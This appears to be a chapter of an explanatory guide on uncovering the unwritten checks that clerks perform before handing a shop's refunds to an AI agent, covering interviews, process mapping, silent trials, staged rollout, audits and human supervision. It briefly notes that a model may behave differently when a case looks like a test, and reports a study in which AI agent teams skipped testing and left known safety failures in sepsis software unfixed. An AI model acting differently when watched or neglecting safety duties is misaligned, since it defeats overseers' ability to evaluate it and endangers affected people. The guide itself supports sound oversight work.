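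Speed matters most where the agent sets its own pace. An agent that pays invoices can't pay more than suppliers send, but one that updates a shop's prices might change 2,000 overnight. With an error rate of 1%, 20 prices would be wrong when the shop opened. An employee who changed 30 an hour at the same error rate would make two or three errors in a working day, and might hear about one before making another.

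Even with invoices, a slow process can protect a company by accident. If the clerk paid them only on Fridays, colleagues had up to a week to question a bad one. An agent that pays within a minute removes that delay. The log will show when the money left, but the bank may not be able to get it back.

A single failure can also cost far more than a basket of groceries. A fraudster who diverts one payment of €50,000 causes the same loss as 20,000 average missed scans, which is about what the example supermarket loses at self-checkout in a year. A company could therefore run an agent for years with a low error rate, then in one afternoon lose everything the agent had saved it. A pilot of a few months would probably miss this risk.

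Yet large, rare losses are also easier to guard against than small, frequent ones. With the small losses at the example supermarket, an extra employee would save at most about €11 an hour. Suppose instead that an accounts department sees 300 changes of bank details a year, and a clerk spends five minutes ringing each supplier to confirm. The calls take 25 hours a year. If they prevent one €50,000 fraud every ten years, they save €200 for each hour of the clerk's time. A company would be foolish to give up that check to save on wages, but it can only keep the check if it knows the clerk was making the calls.

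## How can a deployer find hidden oversight before removing people?

Suppose an online clothing shop wants to hand its refunds to an AI agent. Five clerks, most of them part-time, handle 50,000 refunds a year, or about 1,000 a week. Under the written procedure, they check that the customer bought the item and that the claim arrived within 30 days, then pay. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. Before it lets any of the clerks go, it needs to know what else the clerks do.

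Experienced people leave out much of what they do when they describe their work, because they no longer have to think about it, so a deployer needs more than a list from the clerks. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a test of three experts teaching an emergency operation to open an airway through the front of the neck. They left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions in a detailed list of the steps.

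The shop will learn more from how clerks handled particular refunds. It can watch clerks work, ask them about past cases, map who can stop each payment, search its records, and look at what changes when someone is away. It can also run the agent alongside the clerks without letting it pay anyone.

### Ask about one refund at a time

An observer can start by sitting next to a clerk and noting everything the clerk does that isn't in the written procedure, such as opening an older order or calling the warehouse. A day or two with each clerk should reveal most daily habits, though people may work more carefully when somebody is watching.

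In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) did something similar with software. They recorded the screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks of 48 people doing 16 office tasks, gave the same tasks to four AI agents, and used a language model to group the actions into steps they could compare. Skilled people often stopped to check their work partway through, and people reread the instructions during long tasks. Two of the three people who designed a company web page made it work on phones and tablets too, while every agent's page worked only on a laptop. Those agents are now out of date, but a deployer can still use the method to look for steps that only people take.

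A recording won't explain why a clerk paused over a claim. Cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying how experts think at work, was designed for that problem. One of its best-known interviews is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and two colleagues developed in 1988 in a project with fire commanders, according to Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method*. The interviewer asks about a single real incident. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, describe four passes through the story, which might go like this at the clothing shop:

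| Pass | What the interviewer does | What a clerk might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an incident | Asks for the whole story of a difficult case that the clerk decided, without interrupting | "I held back a €400 refund for a coat." |
| Check the timeline | Retells the story and asks for corrections | "No, I looked at the photo before I rang the warehouse." |
| Go deeper | Asks what the clerk noticed at each decision, what else they considered and how sure they were | "I'd seen that kitchen floor in another customer's photo." |
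| Ask "what if?" | Asks what a beginner would have done, or what would have changed the decision | "A beginner would have paid. The claim met every rule." |

In the last pass, the shop should add its own question about what the clerk would have done with only the information the agent will have. The clerk recognised the floor from a claim three weeks earlier, so an agent that sees one claim at a time would have paid the new one.

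These interviews take time. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, 31 emergency commanders gave just over 51 hours of interviews, an average of more than an hour and a half each. The usual advice is to interview at least three to five experts, so the shop should speak to all five clerks.

For a quicker start, *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides ready-made forms. One is for going through the person's most recent problem with them. Another includes questions such as whether the data ever supported one conclusion when their own judgement supported another. Hoffman also explains that manuals are a poor substitute because they leave out useful rules that nobody would put in an official procedure. For example, a weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If she couldn't see the tenth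 floor by 10 a.m., pilots wouldn't take off until after lunch.

Structured questions uncover some hidden steps, but not all. In the airway study, they raised the share of steps the experts described from 44% to 66%, so about a third stayed hidden. The true share may have been larger, because the researchers built their list of steps from interviews with surgeons, and a step that every surgeon forgot wouldn't be on it. Interviewing three clerks would leave only about 4% of steps hidden if each missed a random third, but they will probably forget many of the same steps, the ones everybody does automatically.

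People also misremember, and some invent a good reason for a decision afterwards. Brown and colleagues reply that the interview is meant to reveal how someone thinks, not to establish exactly what happened. That is a fair answer for a researcher, but a shop deciding which checks to keep needs to know whether the coat story is true, so it should look up the claim.

A Chinese company and Tongji University have built a platform that turns such interviews and work records into instructions for AI agents. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) reports a test with material from 20 practitioners and 177 questions about their work. An agent scored 70.6 on average with no extra material, 79.8 when it could search the practitioners' raw files, and 89.6 when it had the platform's organised account of what they noticed, why they acted and when they would stop. Organising the material raised the score about as much as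 providing the raw files did. But the developers tested their own product, and an agent that answers questions well may still fail to notice something nobody asked about.

### Map who can stop a payment

Interviews show what clerks remember doing. A map of the process can also reveal protection that nobody thinks of as part of their job.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before an accident happens, and engineers use it widely in aviation. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical instructions for it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on an incomplete idea of what causes accidents. STPA focuses particularly on accidents in which every part works as intended. For example, if a thief asks to change a customer's bank details, one agent might correctly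 follow the procedure for the change and another might correctly pay a refund to the new account, sending the money to the thief.

The first step is to list the losses to prevent. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this step for AI agents by listing everyone the agent affects, what each of them values, and how they could lose it. A customer with a valid claim values getting the money, so a wrongful refusal goes on the list along with fraud.

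The shop then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information each person or system gets back. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends including human oversight, training and regulation in the diagram, as well as machines. For each action, the shop asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early, too late or out of order, or if it stopped too soon or went on too long. Finally, it asks why each of these might happen and what would prevent it.

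To plan for removing people, the shop can then cross the clerks off the map and see which actions nobody can stop any more.

| Action | Who can stop or correct it now | Who can do so without the clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a refund of up to €500 | The clerk | Nobody |
| Approve a refund above €500 | The clerk and a team leader | The team leader |
| Send the money | The clerk, until payments go out at 4 p.m. | Nobody, if the agent pays at once |
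| Refuse a refund | The clerk, if the customer rings to object | Nobody, unless the agent passes objections on |

Scheduling the payment run for 4 p.m. or paying invoices only on Fridays leaves time to stop a bad payment, though no clerk would describe the schedule as a check.

Accountants use a similar idea called separation of duties. The person who approves a payment should not also send it or check the accounts afterwards, so a thief needs an accomplice and someone else has a chance to catch a mistake. If one agent does all three jobs, the work still gets done, but nobody independent can object. Splitting the jobs between two copies of the same agent may not help much. Anthropic found that its AI chief executive shared many of the AI shopkeeper's blind spots.

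Doshi and colleagues therefore propose software outside the agent that checks each action before it happens. In their example, an agent rearranging a user's calendar accidentally tells colleagues about a private medical appointment. The software would block some actions, such as emailing private details, and require others, such as telling everyone when a meeting moves. It would allow routine messages and ask the user about doubtful ones. In a simplified mathematical model, a checking program found ways for private data to leak without these rules, but none with them. The team had not yet built the software for real agents, but the four options (block, require, allow and ask) are a useful way to sort a clerk's checks.

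A map like this shows who could stop an action, but not whether they do. The team leader may approve every refund above €500 in two seconds, and the shop would only find out by watching them work. The map also goes out of date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, proposes that safeguards should always match what the AI can do, and the system should restrict the AI whenever the safeguards fall behind. The shop should at least redraw its map whenever it changes the model or gives the agent a new power.

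### Search the records, and check who was away

The shop already has a year of decisions to study. It can write a simple program that applies the official procedure to all 50,000 refunds and lists every case the clerks decided differently. Some of these will be mistakes. Others will show an unwritten rule the clerks follow, such as paying a claim on day 34 because the customer had been in hospital.

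It should also look for cancelled payments, reopened claims, claims that waited unusually long, and notes in free-text boxes. Messages between colleagues often reveal more than the official record, especially ones like "can you hold this one?" or "does this look right to you?" An AI model can read a year of them quickly. The shop should tell staff before searching their messages, partly because people who find out later may move their useful conversations to private phones.

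But records have large gaps. *KUPAS MASTER* notes that they often omit the decisions made along the way, and that people may only talk about rare but serious failures, not record them. If a clerk rings a customer about a suspicious claim and the customer drops it, the record may show only "withdrawn". Much of the useful evidence about self-checkout hardly existed. In its 2022 survey report, ECR Retail Loss was still urging retailers to measure how often alerts occurred, how long customers waited and how many transactions they abandoned.

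A deployer can use staff absences as small natural experiments by checking whether errors rise while someone is away. Suppose 1% of a shop's refunds normally go wrong, and the shop handles 3,000 refunds while its longest-serving clerk is off sick for three weeks. It would expect about 30 errors but finds 48, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The manager asks around and learns that the phone staff usually check with this clerk before promising a refund, which nobody had thought of as part of the clerk's job.

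Sick leave is a better test than a holiday because nobody prepares for it. Before a holiday, a careful clerk finishes the difficult cases and warns colleagues about the rest. Holidays also tend to fall in the same months, when the number of refunds may be unusual. The shop should compare the period of absence with the weeks before and after it and, if possible, with the same period in another year. It should also ask what work colleagues saved for the clerk's return.

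This method works badly for rare errors. If only 2 in 1,000 refunds went wrong, the shop would expect six errors in three weeks, and chance alone would produce nine or more about 15% of the time. Colleagues may also cover for one missing person, which they couldn't do if the whole team left.

Comparing the results of different methods gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose the interviews reveal six hidden functions and the records reveal four, with three on both lists. The interviews found three of the four in the records, or 75%. If they found 75% of all the functions, there are eight in total:

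6 × 4 ÷ 3 = 8

The two lists contain seven different functions, so by this estimate about one is missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The estimate is usually too low for hidden oversight, because a check that is hard to describe is also unlikely to leave a record. In this example, the map and the sick leave add two more functions, the 4 p.m. delay and the advice to phone staff, which makes nine.

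### Run the agent without letting it pay

The most direct way to compare the agent with the clerks is to give it the same refunds and record what it would have done. Hospitals call this a silent trial, or running an AI system in "shadow mode". *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British project in which doctors couldn't see the AI's findings, so the findings couldn't influence their judgement or patients' care. The team compared the results afterwards.

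*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a "read-first" agent that can search, compare and draft but can't change anything in the company's systems. That is a sensible level of access for a silent trial. The agent should see each claim as it stood when the clerk opened it, without the clerk's notes, or it may copy the clerk's answer. The clerk shouldn't see the agent's answer either.

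The shop should compare everything the clerk did with what the agent would have done, not only whether the refund went through. Suppose the trial covers 2,000 refunds, and the two differ in 100 of them. Two reviewers read all 100. In 35 cases the agent had broken a written rule, so it wasn't yet good enough at the job. In 25 the clerk had made a mistake. The other 40 contained an unwritten intervention, where the clerk had done something useful that the procedure didn't mention.

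In 10 of those 40 cases, the clerk paid the refund, as the agent would have, but also told the shop's buyers that a zip kept breaking. A comparison of payments alone would have counted these cases as agreement.

Trials of medical AI often have a similar flaw. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the AI's output against the patient's actual condition, and there was less discussion of how people would work with the system. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that hospitals have no clear guidelines for these trials.

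Deciding what counts as the right answer can be hard. *The silent trial* describes an AI tool for finding blocked kidneys that was graded on whether surgeons had operated. The researchers acknowledge that this decision can vary with the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. If the clothing shop likewise treated the clerk's decision as correct, all 25 clerk errors would count against the agent. The reviewers should instead wait to see whether the parcel arrived, whether the customer complained and whether the bank returned the payment.

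They should also classify the cases separately before comparing notes, because their judgments may differ. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, the judges' agreement at one level scored only 0.167, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The main result didn't depend on the judges, because anyone could check whether money had moved.

A silent trial works best for single decisions, because it can't show how a customer would have responded to the agent. If the clerk asked for a photo when the agent would have asked for a receipt, the shop can note the difference, but it can't tell how the agent's conversation would have ended.

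### What 2,000 refunds can't rule out

The 40 unwritten interventions are 2% of the sample, which suggests about 1,000 a year. With ordinary sampling error, the true number is probably between 700 and 1,300. That is precise enough to plan with, as long as the sample is typical. The shop handles 2,000 refunds in two weeks, so the whole sample could come from two quiet weeks in February and miss whatever happens after Christmas. A better sample would take 40 refunds a week for most of a year, or at least include the busiest weeks.

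Suppose the trial contained no severe case, such as an organised fraud costing €5,000. It would be tempting to conclude that clerks never stop one. But if severe cases make up a share *p* of all refunds, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 2,000 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 2,000 = 0.15%

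Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after seeing no events is about three divided by the number of cases. For 50,000 refunds a year, 0.15% is 75 severe cases. The shop shouldn't expect that many, and the true number may well be zero, but it can't rule out several dozen on this evidence.

At €5,000 each, 75 frauds would cost €375,000 a year. If a refund takes six minutes and a clerk costs €15 an hour, the clerks cost €75,000 a year. The trial therefore can't show that replacing them would save money, even though it had no severe cases. After 10,000 refunds without a severe case, or ten weeks' work, the upper limit would fall to 15 frauds a year, and the possible loss would equal the clerks' wages.

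The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent. If organised frauds come in week-long waves, two weeks of refunds are closer to two observations than to 2,000. *APort Vault* reports no unpermitted transfers in 69,297 evaluations when separate software checked the agents' payments. The rule would put the upper limit on the rate of such transfers at about one in 23,000, but *APort Vault* warns that treating every evaluation as independent would give far too much confidence. Almost half of the outcomes at three of the test's levels came from a single session of attacks.

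Interviews cover a much longer period than a trial. If the clerks have worked there for five years, they have seen 250,000 refunds between them. If they remember only one organised fraud, severe cases are probably much rarer than 75 a year. But the clerks know only about the frauds that somebody caught, so the shop should also check which payments it later wrote off.

It can also test for rare events by creating them. The shop could send 60 forged claims through the normal process, giving some to the clerks and copies of all 60 to the agent. If the agent stopped all 60, the rule of three would put its miss rate at no more than about 5% for forgeries like these, though real fraudsters may use methods the shop didn't think of.

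### Clerks may exaggerate, or keep quiet

Clerks who think the agent will replace them have a reason to make their work sound indispensable. They also have a reason to say nothing, since anything they explain may help the agent replace them. Changing the interview questions won't remove this conflict of interest.

Exaggeration is easier to deal with. A clerk who claims to stop a fraud every week should be able to name a recent one, and the shop can look it up. The shop can also question colleagues separately and ask people who depend on the clerks' work, such as the warehouse manager, who has less reason than the clerks to overstate their value. Hoffman's forms include questions for such "clients", including one about a time when the work made the difference between success and failure. If the shop is still unsure, it should usually keep the check for a while, because an unnecessary check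 wastes a few hours, while a missing one might cost €5,000.

Clerks may hide some of their most useful habits because those habits break the rules. Hoffman observes that experts in complex jobs often depart from what they are supposed to do. For example, a clerk may be told to pay refunds within two days but wait until the parcel arrives, and may fear a warning for admitting it. The shop should promise in writing that it will not discipline anyone for describing a workaround.

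Before interviewing the clerks, the shop should also decide what will happen to them and tell them. If it can guarantee their jobs, or at least good notice and a share of the savings, they have more reason to help. If it plans to dismiss them and says so, it will probably learn less from interviews and have to rely more on records and the silent trial. Hiding the plan might get better answers for a week or two, but it would be dishonest, and the shop would have trouble getting anyone's help once the clerks found out.

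The problem can continue after the agent starts work. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a company that automates without training its staff creates fear and "hidden correction work". If employees quietly fix the agent's mistakes, the agent will look more reliable than it is, and the company may remove the people who correct it. Their paper is a proposal with no field study, but cashiers and attendants have done a lot of similar unrecorded work.

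Honest staff can also miss things. ECR Retail Loss's 2011 survey found little evidence that attendants had seen customers misuse self-checkout. By 2022, attendants attributed an average of 51% of the losses to malicious customers. Misuse may have grown a lot in between, but the earlier attendants could only report what they had noticed.

Other functions become visible only after the people have gone. Some fraudsters may never send a false claim because they know that a person looks at the photos. Like the thefts that cashiers deterred, claims that were never sent leave nothing to find in interviews or records. A silent trial won't reveal this deterrence either, because the fraudsters don't yet know that an agent might be easier to fool. A deployer can use forged claims to test whether the agent would catch additional fraud, but needs a trial in which clerks step back to learn whether fraud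 would increase.

### Decide who takes over each function

The shop now has a list of nine functions and should decide how to handle each one. The agent can take over a check if it has the necessary information and a miss would do little harm or be easy to correct. Ordinary software outside the agent is safer for checks that have to work every time. A person should keep the cases that require authority or depend on knowledge that never reaches the shop's computers.

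The shop can also abandon a function on purpose. Clerks query about 100 doubtful claims a year that are each for less than €5. Paying them all would cost at most €500, and some of the customers are honest and resent being questioned. Whoever decides to stop querying these claims should write down the expected cost and a review date. The shop can then show later that it chose to accept this loss, which many retailers can't show about their losses from self-checkout.

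After giving the agent its new instructions, the shop should test it on new refunds, because an agent that handles the original 40 cases correctly may have learned only those 40. People who keep a function also need enough work to stay good at it. Late claims from customers who were ill or bereaved come up about once a week, so the clerk who decides them should handle some ordinary refunds too.

| Function | How the shop found it | Cases a year | Who takes it over |
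|---|---|---|---|
| Spot one person claiming under several names | Interviews, records, silent trial | 300 | The agent, which compares addresses, bank accounts and photos with past claims |
| Tell buyers about a faulty product | Interviews, silent trial | 250 | Another control: a weekly report of returns for each product |
| Correct a customer who asks for too little | Records, silent trial | 200 | The agent, which checks each claim against the price paid |
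| Hold a refund until the warehouse opens the parcel | Interviews, records, silent trial | 100 | Another control: software that blocks larger refunds until the warehouse confirms |
| Query doubtful claims under €5 | Interviews, silent trial | 100 | Nobody: the shop abandons it and accepts a loss of up to €500 |
| Bend the 30-day rule for illness or bereavement | Interviews, records, silent trial | 50 | A person, to whom the agent passes these claims |
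| Stop an organised fraud | Interviews | None seen; upper limit 75 | A person, who investigates any sudden rise in similar claims |
| Leave time to cancel a payment | Map | Every refund | Another control: payments still go out at 4 p.m. |
| Advise phone staff before they promise a refund | Sick leave | Not yet counted | A person, whose name the phone staff know |

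## How should people be withdrawn, and when should they be brought back?

The clothing shop has decided what to do with each of the clerks' nine functions. To learn whether fraud rises without the clerks, it now has to let the agent pay real refunds, starting with few enough that the shop can afford the losses if fraud does rise.

### Remove the clerks from some regions first

The shop could begin with one type of case, such as refunds up to €50. That limits the damage from any single mistake but gives the shop nothing to compare the results with, because small refunds have always differed from large ones. It should therefore divide its customers as well. If it delivers to ten regions of similar size, the agent could handle these refunds in some regions while clerks keep handling them in the rest, which become the comparison group. A company with many offices could divide those instead.

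Dividing the trial by region can show whether fraudsters change their behaviour, because word can spread in the agent's regions that claims there have become easier. Assigning individual refunds at random would usually make a fairer comparison, but it would miss this change. Fraudsters couldn't tell whether a claim would reach a clerk or the agent, so any change in their behaviour would affect both groups equally.

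The shop should pair regions with similar past losses and draw lots to decide which region in each pair gets the agent. If managers give the agent the quietest regions, it will look better than it is. Dollar General made its shops harder to compare by removing self-checkout first where losses were worst.

| Stage | What the agent decides alone | What the clerks keep | Time before the next stage |
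|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds up to €50 in two regions | Everything else | 3 months |
| 2 | Refunds up to €500 in five regions | The other five regions | 16 months |
| 3 | Refunds up to €500 in eight regions | The last two regions | No end date |

The second stage is long because some losses are slow to appear. A full year covers Christmas and every season's clothes. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer might take another four months to dispute the original payment with the bank.

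Nobody loses their job in the first two stages. During the 16 months, the agent does about 3,300 hours of the clerks' work, worth €50,000, and the shop gives up that saving unless it finds the clerks other useful work. That is a lot for a small company. But after 2,000 refunds in the silent trial, the shop couldn't rule out severe frauds costing €375,000 a year, so the wait seems worth paying for. A month would probably be enough for an agent that only filed meeting notes.

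### Subtract what would have happened anyway

The shop adds up all its refund losses in each group of regions, before and after the agent takes over. Replacing the clerks saves €1,500 in wages per 1,000 refunds, and the shop keeps about €1,000 of that after paying for the agent and the people who check it. The agent is therefore worth having if it adds less than €1,000 of losses per 1,000 refunds.

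The table shows two ways the year might go.

| Losses per 1,000 refunds | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A year of heavy fraud** | | | |
| Regions with the agent | €2,000 | €3,800 | +€1,800 |
| Regions with clerks | €2,100 | €3,300 | +€1,200 |
| **A year with a new warehouse scanner** | | | |
| Regions with the agent | €2,000 | €2,200 | +€200 |
| Regions with clerks | €2,100 | €1,000 | −€1,100 |

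In the year of heavy fraud, losses in the agent's regions rise by €1,800, and a manager looking only at those regions would bring the clerks back. But losses also rose by €1,200 where the clerks were still working, so the agent accounts for only the rest:

€1,800 − €1,200 = €600

That is less than the €1,000 the agent saves, so the shop should carry on.

In the other year, the agent looks almost harmless, with losses up by only €200. But the new scanner cut losses by €1,100 in the clerks' regions, and the agent's regions should have had the same benefit:

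€200 − (−€1,100) = €1,300

Here the agent costs more than it saves, and the clerks should return.

Economists call this subtraction difference-in-differences, and Dollar General's unpublished figures would make it possible. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many code changes a month as before. But some of that rise was unrelated to when each developer took up AI. Measured against colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months, the gain from adopting and using AI was about 46%.

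The method assumes that losses in both groups of regions would have changed by the same amount without the agent. The shop can't prove that, but it can check whether losses in the two groups rose and fell together over the previous two years.

The comparison group also has to stay unaffected by the change. He and colleagues couldn't be sure theirs had, because AI reviewers and unrecorded AI tools may also have helped its developers. They therefore estimated that AI had multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. At the clothing shop, the clerks might get slower because they also handle the agent's escalations.

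Fraudsters could distort the result more seriously by moving from the clerks' regions to the agent's. If they shift claims worth €300 per 1,000 refunds, losses rise by €300 in the agent's group and fall by €300 in the clerks'. This adds €600 to the loss attributed to the agent, although the shop's total losses have not changed. The shop should therefore watch its total losses too.

Rare, large frauds can also distort the comparison. Each group handles about 25,000 refunds a year, so a single €5,000 fraud adds €200 per 1,000 refunds. Three such frauds in the agent's regions would reverse the verdict in the year of heavy fraud. The shop should calculate the result with and without its largest losses, and be wary if the verdict changes.

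### Look for losses outside the refunds department

A manager who checks only the refunds account will miss much of what can go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Where the loss appears | When |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays for a coat that never came back | Warehouse records | After 2 or 3 weeks |
| The agent refuses a valid claim | Complaints, bank disputes and fewer later orders | After a week to a year |
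| Customers ring to ask what the agent's decision meant | The phone team's hours | The same week |
| Nobody tells the buyers about a faulty zip | Next season's returns | After about 6 months |
| An organised fraud succeeds | Payments the shop writes off | After months, or never |

Some of these losses fall on other managers' budgets, and a customer who is wrongly refused bears part of the loss too, much as the police in Shrewsbury bore part of the burden of self-checkout. Someone at the clothing shop has to collect the figures from every department, preferably someone who doesn't run one.

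Recent months look better than they are because some of their losses haven't surfaced yet. If the shop counts this October's losses in December, it should compare them with the losses from last October that it had found by last December, not with last October's complete figure.

### Fix the reversal rules before anyone leaves

Once a company has announced its savings, the managers responsible will explain away a bad result. They may be right, since losses do rise for other reasons, but a limit agreed in advance is harder to dismiss. The clothing shop should write its rules down before the first stage begins.

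| Evidence | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| 35 or more wrong refunds in four weeks, when 20 is normal | Stops adding regions and checks 100 recent refunds in full |
| The agent pays more than 3 of 60 forged claims | Has a clerk approve every payment until a new test goes better |
| The agent pays a fraud of €5,000 or more | Has a clerk approve refunds above €100 until it knows how the fraud worked |
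| At the end of stage 2, the agent has added more than €1,000 of losses per 1,000 refunds | Returns the agent's regions to the clerks |

The rule for wrong refunds covers four weeks because a weekly rule would cause too many false alarms. The agent handles about 500 refunds a week in the second stage. If 1% normally go wrong, the shop expects five errors a week. Even if the weekly limit were twice that, at ten, chance alone would reach it in about 3% of weeks, so the shop would have roughly an 80% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After two or three false alarms, managers would stop taking the rule seriously.

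Over four weeks the shop expects 20 errors, and chance would produce 35 or more in only about one period in 700, so the rule has roughly a 2% chance of a false alarm in a year. If the error rate doubled, the rule would still have about an 80% chance of detecting it in the first four weeks. The response is slower, though, so the shop needs separate rules for severe frauds, which can't wait for a four-week average.

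Managers should be free to bring the clerks back sooner than the rules require. Loosening a rule should need the agreement of someone who doesn't benefit from the savings.

### Check a few refunds completely

Retailers found far more errors when they rechecked whole baskets at random than when they glanced at a few items. The shop should likewise audit a small number of the agent's refunds in full, deciding each claim again from the customer's messages, the photos and the returned parcel. The auditor shouldn't see the agent's decision or explanation until afterwards, because a well-written explanation can make a bad decision look sensible.

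The sample should include claims that the agent refused or closed without an answer. If the shop audits only payments, it will miss every customer who should have been paid but wasn't.

Twenty audits a week come to about 1,000 a year and, at 15 minutes each, cost the shop a little under €4,000. If 2% of the audited decisions turn out to be wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 3%, which is accurate enough to show whether the agent is getting much worse.

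A purely random sample will contain few of the refunds that matter most. In the third stage the agent handles 40,000 refunds a year, and perhaps 400 of them are for more than €300. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of those. The shop could instead audit 200 large refunds and 800 of the others, but then it has to weight the results:

| | Refunds a year | Audited | Wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
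|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above €300 | 400 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| All others | 39,600 | 800 | 8 | 396 |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 416 |

The auditors found 18 errors in 1,000 refunds, or 1.8%, but they deliberately looked where errors were common. The agent's real error rate is closer to 416 in 40,000, or about 1%.

The shop should audit the clerks' refunds in the same way. Otherwise the agent will seem to make more mistakes simply because people check its work more closely. The audits should use real refunds the agent has already decided, because a model may behave differently when a case looks like a test.

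### Keep people who can take the work back

A rule to bring the clerks back is useless if they have left. In the third stage, the agent handles 800 refunds a week, which would take people 80 hours. If the shop needed three months to hire and train new clerks, more than 10,000 refunds would wait or go through an agent the shop no longer trusted. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its 45 job cuts within weeks largely because the employees were still there.

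The two regions that stay with clerks in the third stage help solve this problem. Keeping clerks there costs the shop about €10,000 a year in forgone savings, but it gives the shop a permanent comparison group and people who still decide every sort of refund and can train others. That is a better use of the clerks than having them handle only the cases the agent escalates.

Clerks who move to the phones or the warehouse could agree to return at a week's notice, and spend a day a month on refunds to stay in practice. The shop also has to keep their logins and the old software working. Twice a year, it could switch the agent off for a quiet day to see whether people can cope, so that it doesn't first discover they can't during a fraud.

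Somebody also needs the authority to switch the agent off for longer. The team leader who notices a fraud at 3.30 p.m. has half an hour before the payments go out. If stopping them requires permission from the manager who promised the savings, they will probably go out before the permission comes.

### Can one person supervise the agent?

Many companies will want to keep a supervisor to approve each of the agent's decisions. If the shop gave one person ten hours a week to approve 800 refunds, they would have 45 seconds for each, while a clerk used to take six minutes. The supervisor would have the same problem as a self-checkout attendant with too many machines, who is too busy clearing requests to look around.

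People also seem less likely to approve each action individually as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks for permission before each action unless the user turns this off. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it about 750 times.

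Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they were still overseeing the agent but had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. The company argues that oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

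But the study counted interruptions, not the mistakes users missed. A person who interrupts 9% of turns may be catching nearly every problem or only a few. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder work, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched. And in 17% of the interruptions, users stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is easier to notice than a wrong decision.

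Anthropic's data from other companies' agents suggest that people are less involved in more complex work. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the agents' actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions seemed impossible to undo, which makes light supervision less worrying, but an agent that pays refunds would take such actions much more often. Claude also classified each action itself, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer can usually test the result.

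### When the checkers can't keep up

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers normally reviewed each other's code changes before they went into the product. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

The company coped mostly by using AI to review code. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. People approved about half of all changes without comment, much as before.

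The number of unreviewed changes grew faster than their share of the total. For every 100 changes in early 2025, the company later had about 310. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more careful work in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The company got twice the output, and the share of changes that developers later reversed, one measure of quality, did not rise. This is evidence against the idea that removing human checks always causes losses. Perhaps many of the old reviews had added little, or the AI reviewers caught the same faults.

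However, developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem and undoing the change is the easiest fix. He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code. They could rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline. Self-checkout also looked harmless in 2011, before retailers had better measurements.

### Put one person in charge of the whole process

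Adding more agents to check the first one can create a new problem, because each may leave the overall result to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost.

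With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by one agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they found that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat the problem as outside their own part of the job. Across the models, differences in testing the program, finding the problem and fixing it accounted for 84% of the gap. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people.

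Most of the obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's work, told every agent it was personally responsible for safety, and gave the team a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager agent write down the safety requirements for everyone.

The results varied by model and task. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap on the sepsis task was only about one point. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

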